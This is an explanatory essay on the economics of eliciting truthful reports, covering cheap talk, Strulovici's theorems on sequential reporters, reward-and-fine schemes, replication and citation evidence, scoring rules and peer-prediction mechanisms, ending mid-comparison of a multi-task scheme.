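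Even a witness who prefers one decision to another may be able to convey something. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if nobody can verify it and making it does not in itself affect the speaker's payoff. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses cheap talk by speakers who, like the conviction-seeking prosecutor, care only about what the listener does. In one example, a think tank advises a lawmaker, who can pass either of two reforms or keep the status quo. Exactly one reform is good, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the think tank knows which it is. The lawmaker wants to pass a reform if he is more than 75 per cent sure that it is good, and is indifferent at exactly 75 per cent. Whatever the truth, the think tank gets 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and nothing if he keeps the status quo.

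If the lawmaker simply believed the think tank, it would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also one-third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is then correct exactly 75 per cent of the time, so the lawmaker is willing to toss a coin between passing it and keeping the status quo. The think tank then gets an average of 1 from recommending reform 2, the same as from recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to change what it does. The lawmaker also learns something, because the think tank recommends reform 1 only when that reform is good.

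Lipnowski and Ravid conclude that such a speaker gains credibility by making self-serving messages less informative. The listener therefore gains much less than he would from the whole truth. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) gives the lawmaker in this example a payoff of 3 for the status quo, 4 for the good reform and 0 for the bad one. Without advice he keeps the status quo and gets 3, and with the whole truth he would get 4. The think tank's advice raises his average payoff to about 3.33, which is a third of the possible improvement.

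The example does not contradict Theorem 1, because the think tank already knows the truth. Every message it sends in equilibrium must bring it the same payoff, or it would send only the best one. *Robust Communication* (2025) describes speakers in this position as willing to be honest but having no incentive to be. Because the payoffs are equal, the think tank is willing to use what it knows, but it would have no reason to pay to learn it. If it had to spend even one cent to find out which reform was good, it would not pay and would pick a recommendation at random.

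### How private preferences silence a witness

The think tank is willing to report honestly only if recommending either reform is worth exactly the same to it. Suppose its director has a small private preference, unknown to the lawmaker, so that reform 2 is worth 2.01 to her, or perhaps 1.99. Recommending it is then worth 1.005 or 0.995, while recommending reform 1 is still worth 1. At 2.01 she will always recommend reform 2, and at 1.99 she will always recommend reform 1, whichever reform is good. The tie holds only if the value is exactly 2, which has probability zero if her preference can take any value in a continuous range. The lawmaker can move the tie to a different value by changing how often he passes reform 2, but it will still hold at only one value. The lawmaker therefore can't learn from her advice which reform is good, only which one she prefers.

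Strulovici introduces preferences of this kind in Theorem 3. In each round, the newcomer is now either an investigator, as before, or a witness who receives one of the remaining signals free, and everybody knows which she is. A witness's payoff is

U_i = V_i(m) + ε_i(m_i),

where ε_i(m_i) is a random private liking or dislike for the message she sends. She may shrink from accusing anyone, for instance, or enjoy the attention that an accusation brings. These feelings are unrelated to what she saw. They can be very small, but they have to vary smoothly, so that no exact value has a positive probability.

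The last witness is in Laboratory B's position. If nobody informative will follow her, what she saw has no effect on the value of any message, and she sends the one she privately prefers. An earlier witness has more reason to take account of what she saw, but only to the extent that later reports may expose her. Suppose R is $10,000, her liking for each message varies evenly over a range of $100, and the chance that an informative report follows is one in 10,000 whichever message she sends. What she saw can then change the difference in value between two messages by no more than about $2. This can change her choice only if she otherwise values the two messages within $2 of each other, which happens less than 4 per cent of the time.

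A witness can therefore be informative only if later witnesses may be, and the calculation limits how often. Take the highest rate at which any witness could be informative when further evidence is unlikely and investigators have stopped working. If the chance of further evidence is low enough, every witness must fall short of that rate by a fixed proportion, which is possible only if the rate is zero. In the dollar example, with two possible messages, the rate is zero once the chance of further evidence drops below about one in 800. If the witness's private preferences vary over a range of $1 instead of $100, the threshold is about one in 80,000. Weaker preferences leave more room for honest witnesses, just as a lower cost leaves more room for honest investigators, but the threshold is always above zero.

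Theorem 3 has the same form as Theorem 1. There are positive thresholds, and if F^k is below one of them, neither investigators nor witnesses ever send an informative report.

The theorem needs extra assumptions because what a witness saw could indicate how much evidence is left. It could reveal, for example, that the supply is unlimited, which might make learning possible after all. Strulovici rules this out by assuming that the number of signals is independent of their content and has an *increasing hazard rate*. The hazard rate is the probability that a given signal is the last one, if the supply has lasted that long. When it increases, each discovery makes it more likely that nothing remains. A supply set by the roll of a die meets this condition. The first signal is the last with probability one-sixth, the fifth, if it exists, with probability one half, and the sixth for certain. In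 the archive where every document has an even chance of leading to another, the rate stays constant.

This assumption suits stored blood samples better than scandals. When one patient accuses a doctor of abuse, the public may reasonably suspect there are others, and a second accuser makes a third more likely. The hazard rate then falls as evidence comes out, so Theorem 3 does not apply. Theorem 1 allows for iceberg discoveries without this assumption, but it covers only people who have to pay for their evidence. Neither theorem covers a witness who finds lying unpleasant, because her payoff depends on the truth.

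Other work on cheap talk has found more encouraging results for speakers who are indifferent to the truth. Steg and colleagues studied a speaker whose preferences depend very slightly on the truth and a listener who knows exactly what those preferences are. With two possible states of the world, some informative equilibria persist for whole ranges of such preferences, though none persists for every small change. One of those that persist gives the speaker the highest payoff she could have had when she was indifferent to the truth. These results depend a good deal on the listener knowing the speaker's preferences.

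A speaker who reports on many cases may be informative even if she has secret tastes. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows that if the overall frequency of each message is fixed, a speaker with no stake in the truth gains nothing by misreporting. Suppose the think tank must recommend reform 1 in exactly one-third of its reports. Its total payoff is the same whichever cases get that recommendation, so it loses nothing by recommending reform 1 where that is the better reform. A constant private liking for reform 2 would not matter, since the think tank could not recommend that reform more often. But the method requires a long series of similar cases, and Strulovici's witness speaks only once, about one fact.

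An intermediary can also help, even one who is on the speaker's side. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) studies an intermediary who wants the speaker to do as well as possible and passes on the speaker's reports under a fixed rule that adds some randomness. In one example, a seller advertises through an agency, and both the buyer and the seller do better than if they dealt with each other directly. But the buyer has to trust the agency to follow its rule, so someone may have to check that it does.

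### The four conditions for failure

Strulovici names four conditions that together make learning fail:

1. The reporters do not care about the truth.
2. The evidence is subject to attrition.
3. No later event makes the truth public.
4. The reporters speak one after another.

Attrition here means that the chance of finding more evidence falls fast enough to cross one of the thresholds. Using up evidence is not enough. Each discovery in the archive also leaves one fewer unread document, yet learning is possible there. The theorems also depend on conditions that the list leaves out: investigators face a cost, witnesses have private preferences that vary smoothly, and everyone knows that nobody cares about the truth.

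Strulovici treats the theorems as a reference point and does not claim that learning fails in practice. If a public of this kind does learn a fact through intermediaries, at least one of the theorems' conditions must be missing. The list of conditions can therefore be used to examine particular cases. Someone who trusts a laboratory's result, for example, can ask whether the sample can be tested again, whether the truth will come out anyway, whether another laboratory is testing independently at the same time, or whether somebody involved wants the right answer. If the answer to all four is no, the laboratory's incentives give no reason to trust the result.

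Removing one of the conditions makes learning possible but does not guarantee it. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) examines two agents who can each pay to learn the truth and then report to a planner. By making each agent's payment depend on both reports, the planner can give both a reason to learn the truth, even if neither cares about it and the cost is high. But however large the payments, there is always another equilibrium in which neither agent pays to learn anything and the planner's decision is unrelated to the truth.

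## Which rewards and punishments bring truthful reports when evidence lasts?

Physicists can measure the mass of the electron repeatedly, and any number of people can read a proof. Strulovici calls such evidence reproducible. No investigator ever holds the last piece of it, so the collapse that began with Laboratory B cannot start. But lasting evidence does not by itself give anyone a reason to examine it. Someone who does not care whether a proof is correct can save effort by declaring it correct without reading it.

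According to Strulovici's Theorem 2, a planner can give an investigator a reason to examine the evidence using only rewards and punishments. His Proposition 1 describes the payments for the simplest case, in which the supply of evidence is unlimited and every search succeeds. The planner picks a low and a high level of public belief, such as 1 per cent and 99 per cent, and can then find payments that lead every investigator to work and report truthfully until public belief passes one of the two levels. The investigators then stop working, and the planner rewards or punishes everyone who reported.

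### How the payments work

An investigator's pay depends on her own report, on what the public believed just before she made it, and on where the public's belief finally ended up. If the final belief agrees with her report, the report is vindicated and she gets a reward. If it disagrees, she pays a fine. A report that goes against the prevailing belief earns a large reward if it is vindicated, and a report that goes along with it earns little. (Self-resolving prediction markets, which pay forecasters by what later forecasters say, rest on a similar idea.)

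The planner sets each reward so that guessing is worth nothing on average. Let Q be the fine, and let a be the chance of vindication for someone who sends a report without having worked. The reward is

Q × (1 − a)/a.

A report earns Q × (1 − a)/a if it is later vindicated and loses Q if it is not. A guesser is vindicated with probability a, so she gains nothing on average. An investigator who works and reports what she finds has a higher probability of vindication, b, because the people after her examine the same fact. Her average gain is Q × (b − a)/a. The planner can make this larger than the cost of working by raising Q, however small the difference between b and a.

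### A worked example

Suppose laboratories are testing whether heat treatment strengthens an alloy. At first the public thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely. Each test gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, so a truthful "yes" doubles the odds of "yes" and a truthful "no" halves them. Reporting stops when the probability of "yes" reaches 4/5 or 1/5, which happens as soon as one answer leads the other by two reports.

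If the first laboratory says "yes" without running a test, the public believes it and raises its probability of "yes" to 2/3. One more "yes" would raise it to 4/5 and settle the question. Later tests will bring the public's belief to 4/5 with probability 14/15 if the true answer is "yes", and with probability 7/15 if it is "no", because the made-up report has already raised that belief. The laboratory considers both answers equally likely, so its chance of vindication is the average of the two, 0.7. The reward for a vindicated "yes" is therefore 3Q/7.

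A laboratory that runs the test and sees "yes" puts the probability of "yes" at 2/3. Its chance of vindication is then 2/3 × 14/15 + 1/3 × 7/15, which is 7/9, and it expects to earn

7/9 × 3Q/7 − 2/9 × Q = Q/9.

If the test showed "no" and the laboratory says "yes" anyway, its chance of vindication drops to 28/45 and it expects to lose Q/9. The calculation is the same with the two answers swapped. The first laboratory therefore expects to earn Q/9, before costs, by testing and telling the truth, and nothing by guessing.

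If the first report was "yes", the second laboratory starts from a public belief of 2/3. A second "yes" raises the belief to 4/5 and ends reporting, so it is certain to be vindicated and earns nothing. A "no" returns the belief to 1/2, and others carry on testing. A guesser who said "no" would have a 0.4 chance of vindication, which makes the reward for a vindicated "no" 1.5Q. A laboratory that runs the test will see "no" with probability 4/9. It then considers both answers equally likely, so it has an even chance of gaining 1.5Q or losing Q, and expects to gain Q/4. Before it runs the test, its expected reward is therefore 4/9 of Q/4, which is Q/9 again.

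| Public belief in "yes" before the report | Report | Reward if vindicated | Fine if contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | "yes" or "no" | 3Q/7 | Q |
| 2/3 | "yes" | 0 | none, because reporting stops |
| 2/3 | "no" | 1.5Q | Q |
| 1/3 | "no" | 0 | none, because reporting stops |
| 1/3 | "yes" | 1.5Q | Q |

Testing is worth its cost c if Q/9 is at least c, so the fine has to be at least 9c. The fine must be this large because a laboratory's own test raises its chance of vindication only from 70 to 78 per cent. (Strulovici's printed formula for the payoff from working mistakenly combines the worker's chance of vindication with the guesser's chance of contradiction, which would give the first laboratory's gain from a "yes" as Q/30.) The public needs 3.6 reports on average to reach a conclusion, and the conclusion is right 80 per cent of the time. With the fine at 9c, rewards minus fines average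 c per laboratory, so the planner's expected spending is only about 3.6c in total.

Like Laboratory B, the laboratory whose report ends the process is never checked, but its own report determines whether it is last. If it says "yes" at a belief of 2/3, the investigation ends and it earns nothing. It can make money only by saying "no", which keeps the investigation going and lets later reports contradict it. If its test showed "yes", a false "no" would cost it Q/5 on average, so it reports "yes".

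### The price of near-certainty

A public that wants to be right more than 80 per cent of the time can set the two stopping points further apart. The same calculation then gives these figures for tests that are right two-thirds of the time:

| Probability of the leading answer when reporting stops | Smallest fine that works | Highest reward | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9c | 13.5c | 3.6 |
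| 94% | 3.9c | 37c | 10.6 |
| 99.2% | 3.1c | 261c | 20.7 |

The fine can be smaller because more tests follow each report, making the final belief more likely to match the truth. But the highest reward keeps growing. It goes to a laboratory that says "no" when the public is already 98.5 per cent sure of "yes". A guesser who did this would be vindicated only 1.2 per cent of the time, so the reward has to be 84 times the fine. The highest reward roughly doubles each time the planner halves the remaining risk of error.

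Under Proposition 1, society can reach any degree of accuracy short of certainty, but only if the rewards can be as large as necessary. If rewards are capped, the scheme eventually cannot reward dissent enough, and learning stops. This may do little harm when the public is already 99 per cent sure and has little use for another test. But an early run of misleading results can settle a question wrongly for good, because nobody has a reason to reopen it.

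### When the evidence may run out

The scheme needs a different version when evidence is limited, as in the archive where each document has an even chance of leading to another. Strulovici writes ρ (rho) for the chance that another signal exists after each one. In that archive ρ is 1/2, and with reproducible evidence it is 1. Theorem 2 holds for any constant ρ above zero.

In this version of the scheme, historians report in turn until their reports reach one of the two thresholds or one of them finds nothing. If a historian finds nothing before a threshold is reached, the investigation ends without a verdict and nobody receives a reward or a fine. A historian will therefore put less effort into her report, since it may never be tested. To compensate, Strulovici scales up the rewards and fines according to the chance of reaching a threshold.

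But multiplying the reward and the fine by the same number is not quite enough. After an initial "yes", one more "yes" reaches the upper threshold, while reaching the lower one takes three more "no" reports than "yes" reports. Documents are much more likely to run out on the longer path, so a false "yes" is contradicted less often. With the old ratio of reward to fine, guessing would be profitable. The planner has to lower the reward relative to the fine until the expected gain from guessing is zero again.

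With the stopping points still at 4/5 and 1/5, and documents still pointing the right way two-thirds of the time, the smallest fine that works rises from 9c to about 14c if each document has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another. If the chance is 50 per cent, the fine rises to about 115c and the highest reward to about 173c, and only 31 per cent of investigations would ever reach a verdict. Such an archive allows learning in theory, but it would need payments that few historical institutes could afford.

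Theorem 2 assumes that the planner can choose the rewards after she knows ρ, so it does not guarantee that learning is possible under existing rewards. If the law or the budget limits the difference between the best and worst payoffs to 100c, this scheme fails in the archive with even chances, although another scheme might succeed.

Strulovici adds that the construction still works with two complications. If investigators sometimes overlook evidence, the planner pays nothing for a search that finds nothing and raises the other payments accordingly. If each piece of evidence also decays at a steady rate, learning can still continue, because the chance of finding something never falls below some positive level.

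### What the scheme takes for granted

Proposition 1 establishes that honest reporting is one equilibrium under these payments, but it does not rule out others. The planner cannot see tests or private beliefs, so in practice she has to pay according to the tally of reports. Suppose that every laboratory says "yes" without testing and expects the others to do so too. The tally reaches the upper threshold after two reports, and the first laboratory collects 3Q/7, or 3.9c. In the honest equilibrium, with the fine at 9c, it would only have covered its costs. A laboratory that reported "no" would pay the fine. The public may recognize that the reports are uninformative and keep its belief at 1/2, but the planner still owes the money.

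The scheme also assumes that everyone starts with the same belief. A laboratory that is privately 80 per cent sure of "yes" would do best to report "yes" without testing, and could expect to gain 0.2Q. The public would then mistake its hunch for a test result. The planner could not correct the payments for this unless she knew about the hunch. She must also know how accurate the tests are, because the rewards depend on it.

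The planner also has to keep her promises. She owes the largest rewards when a lone dissenter turns out to have been right, which may be when she least wants to pay. An agency that has spent years recommending the heat treatment would be reluctant to reward the laboratory that discredited it. Since the payments depend only on public reports, outsiders can see when she has broken her word, but someone still has to make her pay, and that person's motives matter too.

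Fines are also a practical problem, because an employer can withhold a bonus or dismiss someone but can rarely collect a sum many times larger than the cost of the work. The planner could instead pay every laboratory 9c in advance and take it back from those whose reports are contradicted. This would not change the laboratories' choices, but each would receive 10c on average for work that costs c, and the whole investigation would cost 36c instead of 3.6c.

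Finally, the evidence has to be independent as well as lasting. Strulovici gives the example of a video that clearly shows a criminal's face. Investigators can watch it repeatedly, but even a hundred reports on it are no more reliable than the video, which someone may have fabricated. Similarly, a laboratory can copy a DNA sample for others to test, but the sample it passes on may be artificial or come from somewhere other than the crime scene. If all the alloy samples came from one contaminated batch, the laboratories would tend to agree on the wrong answer, and the scheme would reward them for it.

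### Does science pay this way?

Science looks like the most natural place to find something like Strulovici's scheme, because scientists publish one after another, their readers revise their beliefs, and many experiments can be repeated. If science worked that way, researchers whose findings failed later tests would lose a great deal, and those who rightly challenged an accepted finding would gain more than those who confirmed it.

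Citations are the easiest reward to measure, and most universities consider them when deciding on promotions. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate by testing their claims again with new data. The papers came from leading journals in psychology and economics and from *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate gathered about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, and the gap did not narrow significantly after the projects published their results. Of about 2,000 citations that the failed papers received after those results came out, only 12 per cent mentioned the failure.

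Specialists bet on the outcomes before the replications were run, and the papers they expected to fail were also cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though their data cannot establish this. Strulovici's scheme also pays more for surprising reports, but only after later investigators confirm them, and it fines the reporter if they do not. An author who publishes a surprising paper in a good journal, by contrast, gets most of her reward on the day it appears.

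Suppose that, in the alloy example, a journal gives each laboratory a benefit worth b for reporting "yes", whatever happens later. The fine needed to keep everyone honest then rises from 9c to 9c + 5b. If publication is worth ten times the cost of the test (b = 10c), the fine must be 59c.

A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Carol Ting raised this objection to the citation study in a comment quoted in a 2024 blog post, also called *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, and noted that the psychology project had itself warned against reading its results as such proof. Her objection weakens the claim that false findings attract more citations, but it matters less for the question of rewards. Whether or not the original findings were true, later tests had failed to replicate them, and hardly anyone who cited them mentioned this.

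Other researchers have tried to measure the penalty for a failed replication. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, tracked citations of 98 articles from 2008 whose replication attempts were published in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, which examined 95 replications from the same project, found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results.

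These samples may have been too small to reveal a modest decline. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations before and after the failure for each of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. This avoids comparing papers that may have differed from the start. They estimated that citations fell by 14 per cent on average, from about 24 to 21 a year, and that the decline grew with time. Other criticism of the same findings may explain part of it, because the failures were not randomly assigned. Approving citations probably fell somewhat more, since some of the remaining citations are critical.

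Even with a 14 per cent penalty, a failed paper keeps about six-sevenths of the citations it would otherwise have received. The penalty also comes late. The typical paper in this sample appeared in 2007 and failed to replicate in 2017, by which time many of its authors would already have had the jobs and promotions it helped them get. None of these studies measured embarrassment or the loss of colleagues' trust, which could matter more to researchers than a few missing citations.

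### What dissenters earn

In economics, the penalty seems to be smaller still. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Such comments challenge earlier papers in the same journal, usually by reanalysing their data. After a comment was published, it averaged seven citations a year, while the original paper averaged 74. The researchers saw no effect on the original's citations, even when the comment had found serious problems, but they relied on graphs rather than a statistical test and could easily have missed a small effect. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) used a more formal method, comparing 204 replicated studies with similar papers drawn from a pool of 112,000. According to Ankel-Peters and colleagues, it did not find a penalty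 either.

Casual citations may hide how better-informed readers reacted. To check this, Ankel-Peters and colleagues looked at 205 citations of the original papers by articles in the *American Economic Review* and two other prominent journals of the same association. Only 41 also cited the comment. The researchers surveyed the economists on both sides too, and they often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. In the alloy example, a laboratory can tell at once whether the final belief supports its report, but in economics the two sides may still be arguing about this years later.

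Former editors of the journal told the researchers why so few people write comments. Orley Ashenfelter believes that comments count for less than other publications in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt expects a critical comment to bring months of argument with the original authors, and suspects that many economists would rather write a new paper that makes the criticism in passing. Comments made up more than 10 per cent of the journal's papers in the 1980s but 2 to 3 per cent in recent years, partly because most of the earlier comments dealt with theory, which now takes up less of the journal.

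An extreme case from psychology is Ellen Langer's famous 1975 paper on the "illusion of control", people's tendency to think they can influence chance events. A 2021 replication with more than 10,800 participants, 17 times as many as the original, did not support her findings. According to the Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, the replication received 42 citations in its first four years, while the original was still receiving about 200 a year. Strulovici's scheme would have reversed these rewards, because once the public leans towards an answer, confirming it earns little or nothing and a successful challenge earns the most.

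### How often findings survive a second test

The largest recent check on published findings took place outside this system of rewards. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US Department of Defense, paid for a programme called SCORE. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In the part described in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), teams tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from psychology to business. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance, and most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size.

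Of the 164 papers, 49 per cent replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern. About 10 per cent produced a significant result with an opposing pattern, and the rest showed no significant effect. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The teams began with a random selection of papers but could attempt only those they had the means and expertise to replicate, so the papers they completed are not a perfect sample of the literature.

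The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The same study applied 13 definitions, which gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) treats this as a basic difficulty with all such projects. It is also a difficulty for Strulovici's scheme, because the planner has to say in advance which results count as a "yes", and researchers who could be fined would dispute her choice.

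A replication success rate of about one half can occur even when all the authors are honest and careful. Two honest laboratories in the alloy example would get the same answer only 56 per cent of the time, because each test is wrong one time in three. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) also concludes that findings can replicate poorly even if nobody has manipulated an analysis and journals publish everything. Fining every author whose paper failed a single replication would therefore punish many honest authors. Strulovici's scheme avoids this by waiting until the reports together have moved public belief to a threshold.

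Most published findings never receive enough follow-up to settle them. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* describes replications as very rare, at least in the behavioural sciences. If no more than one finding in twenty were ever settled, and rewards and fines applied only to those, the fine in the alloy example would have to rise from 9c to 180c. Big programmes such as SCORE help mainly by making a later check more likely. They would affect what researchers do now only if they continued and researchers expected their own papers to be among those selected.

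Checks take much less work when the evidence is a data file. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reanalysed 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. They could computationally reproduce more than 85 per cent of the published claims. When they varied the analysis in reasonable ways, 72 per cent of the significant estimates remained significant and kept their direction, and the typical effect was 99 per cent of its original size. These figures are not comparable with SCORE's replication rate, because a reanalysis uses the same data, including any errors in them. But the files come close to reproducible evidence in Strulovici's sense. More experienced teams found less robustness, so a single favourable report from an inexperienced team may be weak evidence that a result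 is robust.

In Strulovici's model everyone hears every report, but a scientist may cite a discredited paper because she has never heard of the replication. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, describe searching for replications in supplementary files, on preprint servers and on websites that no longer exist. They have worked with more than 200 volunteers to build a database of over 2,100 pairs of original studies and replications, and a tool that alerts researchers when a paper in their reference library has a replication. If researchers mostly fail to cite replications because they don't know about them, such tools should make failed replications hurt the original authors more, even if universities don't change how they reward people.

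Evidence from retractions suggests that publicity matters. A retraction is a public notice, usually from the journal, that a paper is no longer reliable. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared citations before and after retraction and found that they fell more sharply for highly cited papers, whose retractions also attracted more attention. Researchers evidently can stop citing a paper when they hear clearly that it is unreliable. A failed replication is usually a much less clear sign that a paper is unreliable, and no journal has to announce it.

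## Can reports be judged against one another if the truth never comes out?

Strulovici's theorems apply to people who report one after another. Suppose instead that the two doping laboratories each announce a result before hearing the other's. Then neither is in Laboratory B's position of going last, so an agency could pay each laboratory according to what the other reports. Economists and computer scientists have designed many such schemes, mostly for product reviews and online surveys. The schemes are based partly on an older method of paying forecasters.

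### Paying forecasters when the truth comes out

Suppose a weather forecaster thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent. If a television station pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she earns the most by announcing 100 per cent. That earns her 0.7 on average, while the honest forecast earns 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is *strictly proper* if the forecaster always expects to earn most by announcing exactly what she believes. The quadratic rule, for example, pays

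2 × (the probability she gave to what happened) − (the sum of the squares of all her probabilities).

Under this rule the honest forecast still earns 0.58 on average, but announcing 100 per cent earns 0.4 and 50 per cent earns 0.5. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Its payments are never positive, so the station would have to add a fixed sum.

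Scoring rules can reward effort as well as honesty, because a better-informed forecaster expects a higher score. If the truth came out later in the alloy example, a simple bonus of 6c for the right answer would cover the cost of a test, since testing raises a laboratory's chance of being right from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Paying for agreement

When the truth stays hidden, the agency can compare a laboratory's report with another laboratory's instead. Suppose two laboratories test the alloy at the same time, and each receives a bonus B if their reports agree. If both are honest, they are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so they agree with probability 5/9. A laboratory that guesses while the other one tests will agree with it half the time. Testing therefore raises the expected bonus by B/18, so B must be at least 18c to cover the cost of testing. That is three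 times the bonus needed when the truth comes out, because the other laboratory is often wrong.

A laboratory that has run the test also has a reason to report the result honestly, because if it saw "yes", the other laboratory will say "yes" with probability 5/9. Paying 9c for agreement and charging 9c for disagreement gives each laboratory the same incentives but costs the agency only c per laboratory on average.

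Two samples are enough for this, although Theorem 1 rules out any learning from two samples if the laboratories report in turn. The scheme can also overcome a bias. If each laboratory gains b whenever it says "yes", the bonus must rise to 18c + 9b, which is 108c when b is ten times the cost of the test.

### From agreement to prediction

Paying for agreement fails when one answer is much more common than the other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example that can be read as a product review. A product is equally likely to be good or mediocre. A good one satisfies 85 per cent of its buyers and a mediocre one satisfies 45 per cent. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude the product is probably mediocre, but there is still a 54 per cent chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If she is paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she will say she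 was satisfied.

Their solution, the *peer-prediction method*, treats her report as a forecast of another buyer's report. The review site calculates the chance that another buyer will be satisfied as 54 per cent if she says she was dissatisfied and 71 per cent if she says she was satisfied. It scores this forecast against what the other buyer says. Under the logarithmic rule, a dissatisfied buyer loses 0.69 points on average if she is honest and about 0.75 if she lies. She doesn't have to calculate anything herself, provided she trusts the site to do it properly. In the alloy example, where the two answers are equally likely, the method amounts to rewarding agreement.

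Sixteen years before Strulovici's paper, Miller and colleagues also noticed that honesty can unravel if, say, ten people review a product in turn and the site scores each against the next. They suggested putting the last three into a "ring". The site would score the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and would keep their reports secret until it had received all three.

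However, the site must know how common good products are and how often each kind satisfies people, and the buyers must agree with its figures. A buyer with extra information about what others will say may try to match them instead of reporting her own experience. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) proves that paying only for agreement brings out only what the players all know in common. For example, if both doping laboratories have read the same newspaper story accusing the athlete, they can agree by repeating the accusation.

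Honesty may also depend on how people value the payments. A laboratory that keeps its contract only if its score passes a cut-off cares about its chance of passing, not its average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no existing method naturally guarantees honesty in such cases without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are only two possible signals. For people who dislike risk, Miller and colleagues mention the older remedy of paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

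### When everyone gives the same answer

The two alloy laboratories can earn the bonus much more easily by both always saying "yes", since they then agree every time and never have to run a test. With B at 18c, each makes 18c this way, while honest testing leaves each with only 9c after costs. This is an equilibrium, because a laboratory that expects "yes" from the other would lose money by doing anything else. Always saying "no" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Even if both laboratories toss coins, neither can do better by running a test.

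Honest testing is also fragile. Suppose one laboratory suspects, with probability x, that the other will say "yes" without testing. Compared with saying "yes" blindly, testing changes its chance of agreement by

(1 − x)/18 − x/2,

which is negative once x exceeds 10 per cent. At that level of suspicion no bonus is large enough to make testing worthwhile, because a larger bonus also raises the reward for the blind "yes". If the bonus is 36c, twice the minimum, a suspicion of just over 5 per cent is enough to stop the laboratory from testing. Strulovici makes the same objection in general terms, warning that slight uncertainty about what other investigators will do can destroy the informative equilibrium.

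People can also end up giving the same answer without planning to. Suppose teachers can see fine differences in essay quality but may only grade essays "high" or "low", and are paid for agreeing with a second grader. If most essays are above the dividing line, a teacher with a borderline essay expects the second grader to say "high", so she says "high" too. Once everyone does this, the dividing line is lower, and an essay at the new line is even more likely to get a "high" from the second grader. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that, in settings like this, the line tends to keep moving until everyone gives the same grade.

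One response is to make collusion less profitable. Miller and colleagues propose funding each person's payment from somebody else's, so that the payments add up to zero and the group cannot enrich itself. With at least three laboratories, this would reduce each one's gain from always saying "yes" from 9c to c, but the laboratories would still save the cost of the tests. Another response is to change the payments so that honesty earns the most. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows how to do this when there are two possible signals. The uninformative equilibria remain, however, and people who expect everyone else to play one still have no reason to be honest.

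### Surprising answers and repeated questions

Two other fixes change what the agency asks. In Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted, and separately rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a large number of laboratories test the alloy and the heat treatment does work. Two-thirds of them see "yes" and predict that 56 per cent of the others will say "yes", while those that saw "no" predict 44 per cent. The average prediction is about 52 per cent, but 67 per cent say "yes". Because "yes" is more common than predicted, it earns a bonus, and "no" earns a penalty. A laboratory that saw "yes" thinks "yes" is more likely to earn the bonus than "no", so it does best to say "yes". If all the laboratories said "yes" without testing,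 and predicted as much, "yes" would be as common as predicted and would earn no bonus.

Unlike peer prediction, the truth serum does not require the agency to know what people believed beforehand. But it only works if there are many people and they started with the same beliefs, so it is useless for two blood samples. It also doubles the number of questions. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee warn in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (2025) that this can be costly and reduce the quality of the answers.

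The other repair, from Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, uses many questions of the same kind. Two laboratories each test a long list of alloys, about half of which respond to heat treatment. They receive B when their reports on the same alloy match, but lose B when one laboratory's report on an alloy matches the other's report on a different alloy. The second comparison measures how often they would agree by chance.

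| What both laboratories do | Agreement on the same alloy | Agreement on different alloys | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and report honestly | 5/9 | 1/2 | B/18 |
| Toss coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "yes" to even serial numbers | 1 | 1/2 | B/2 |

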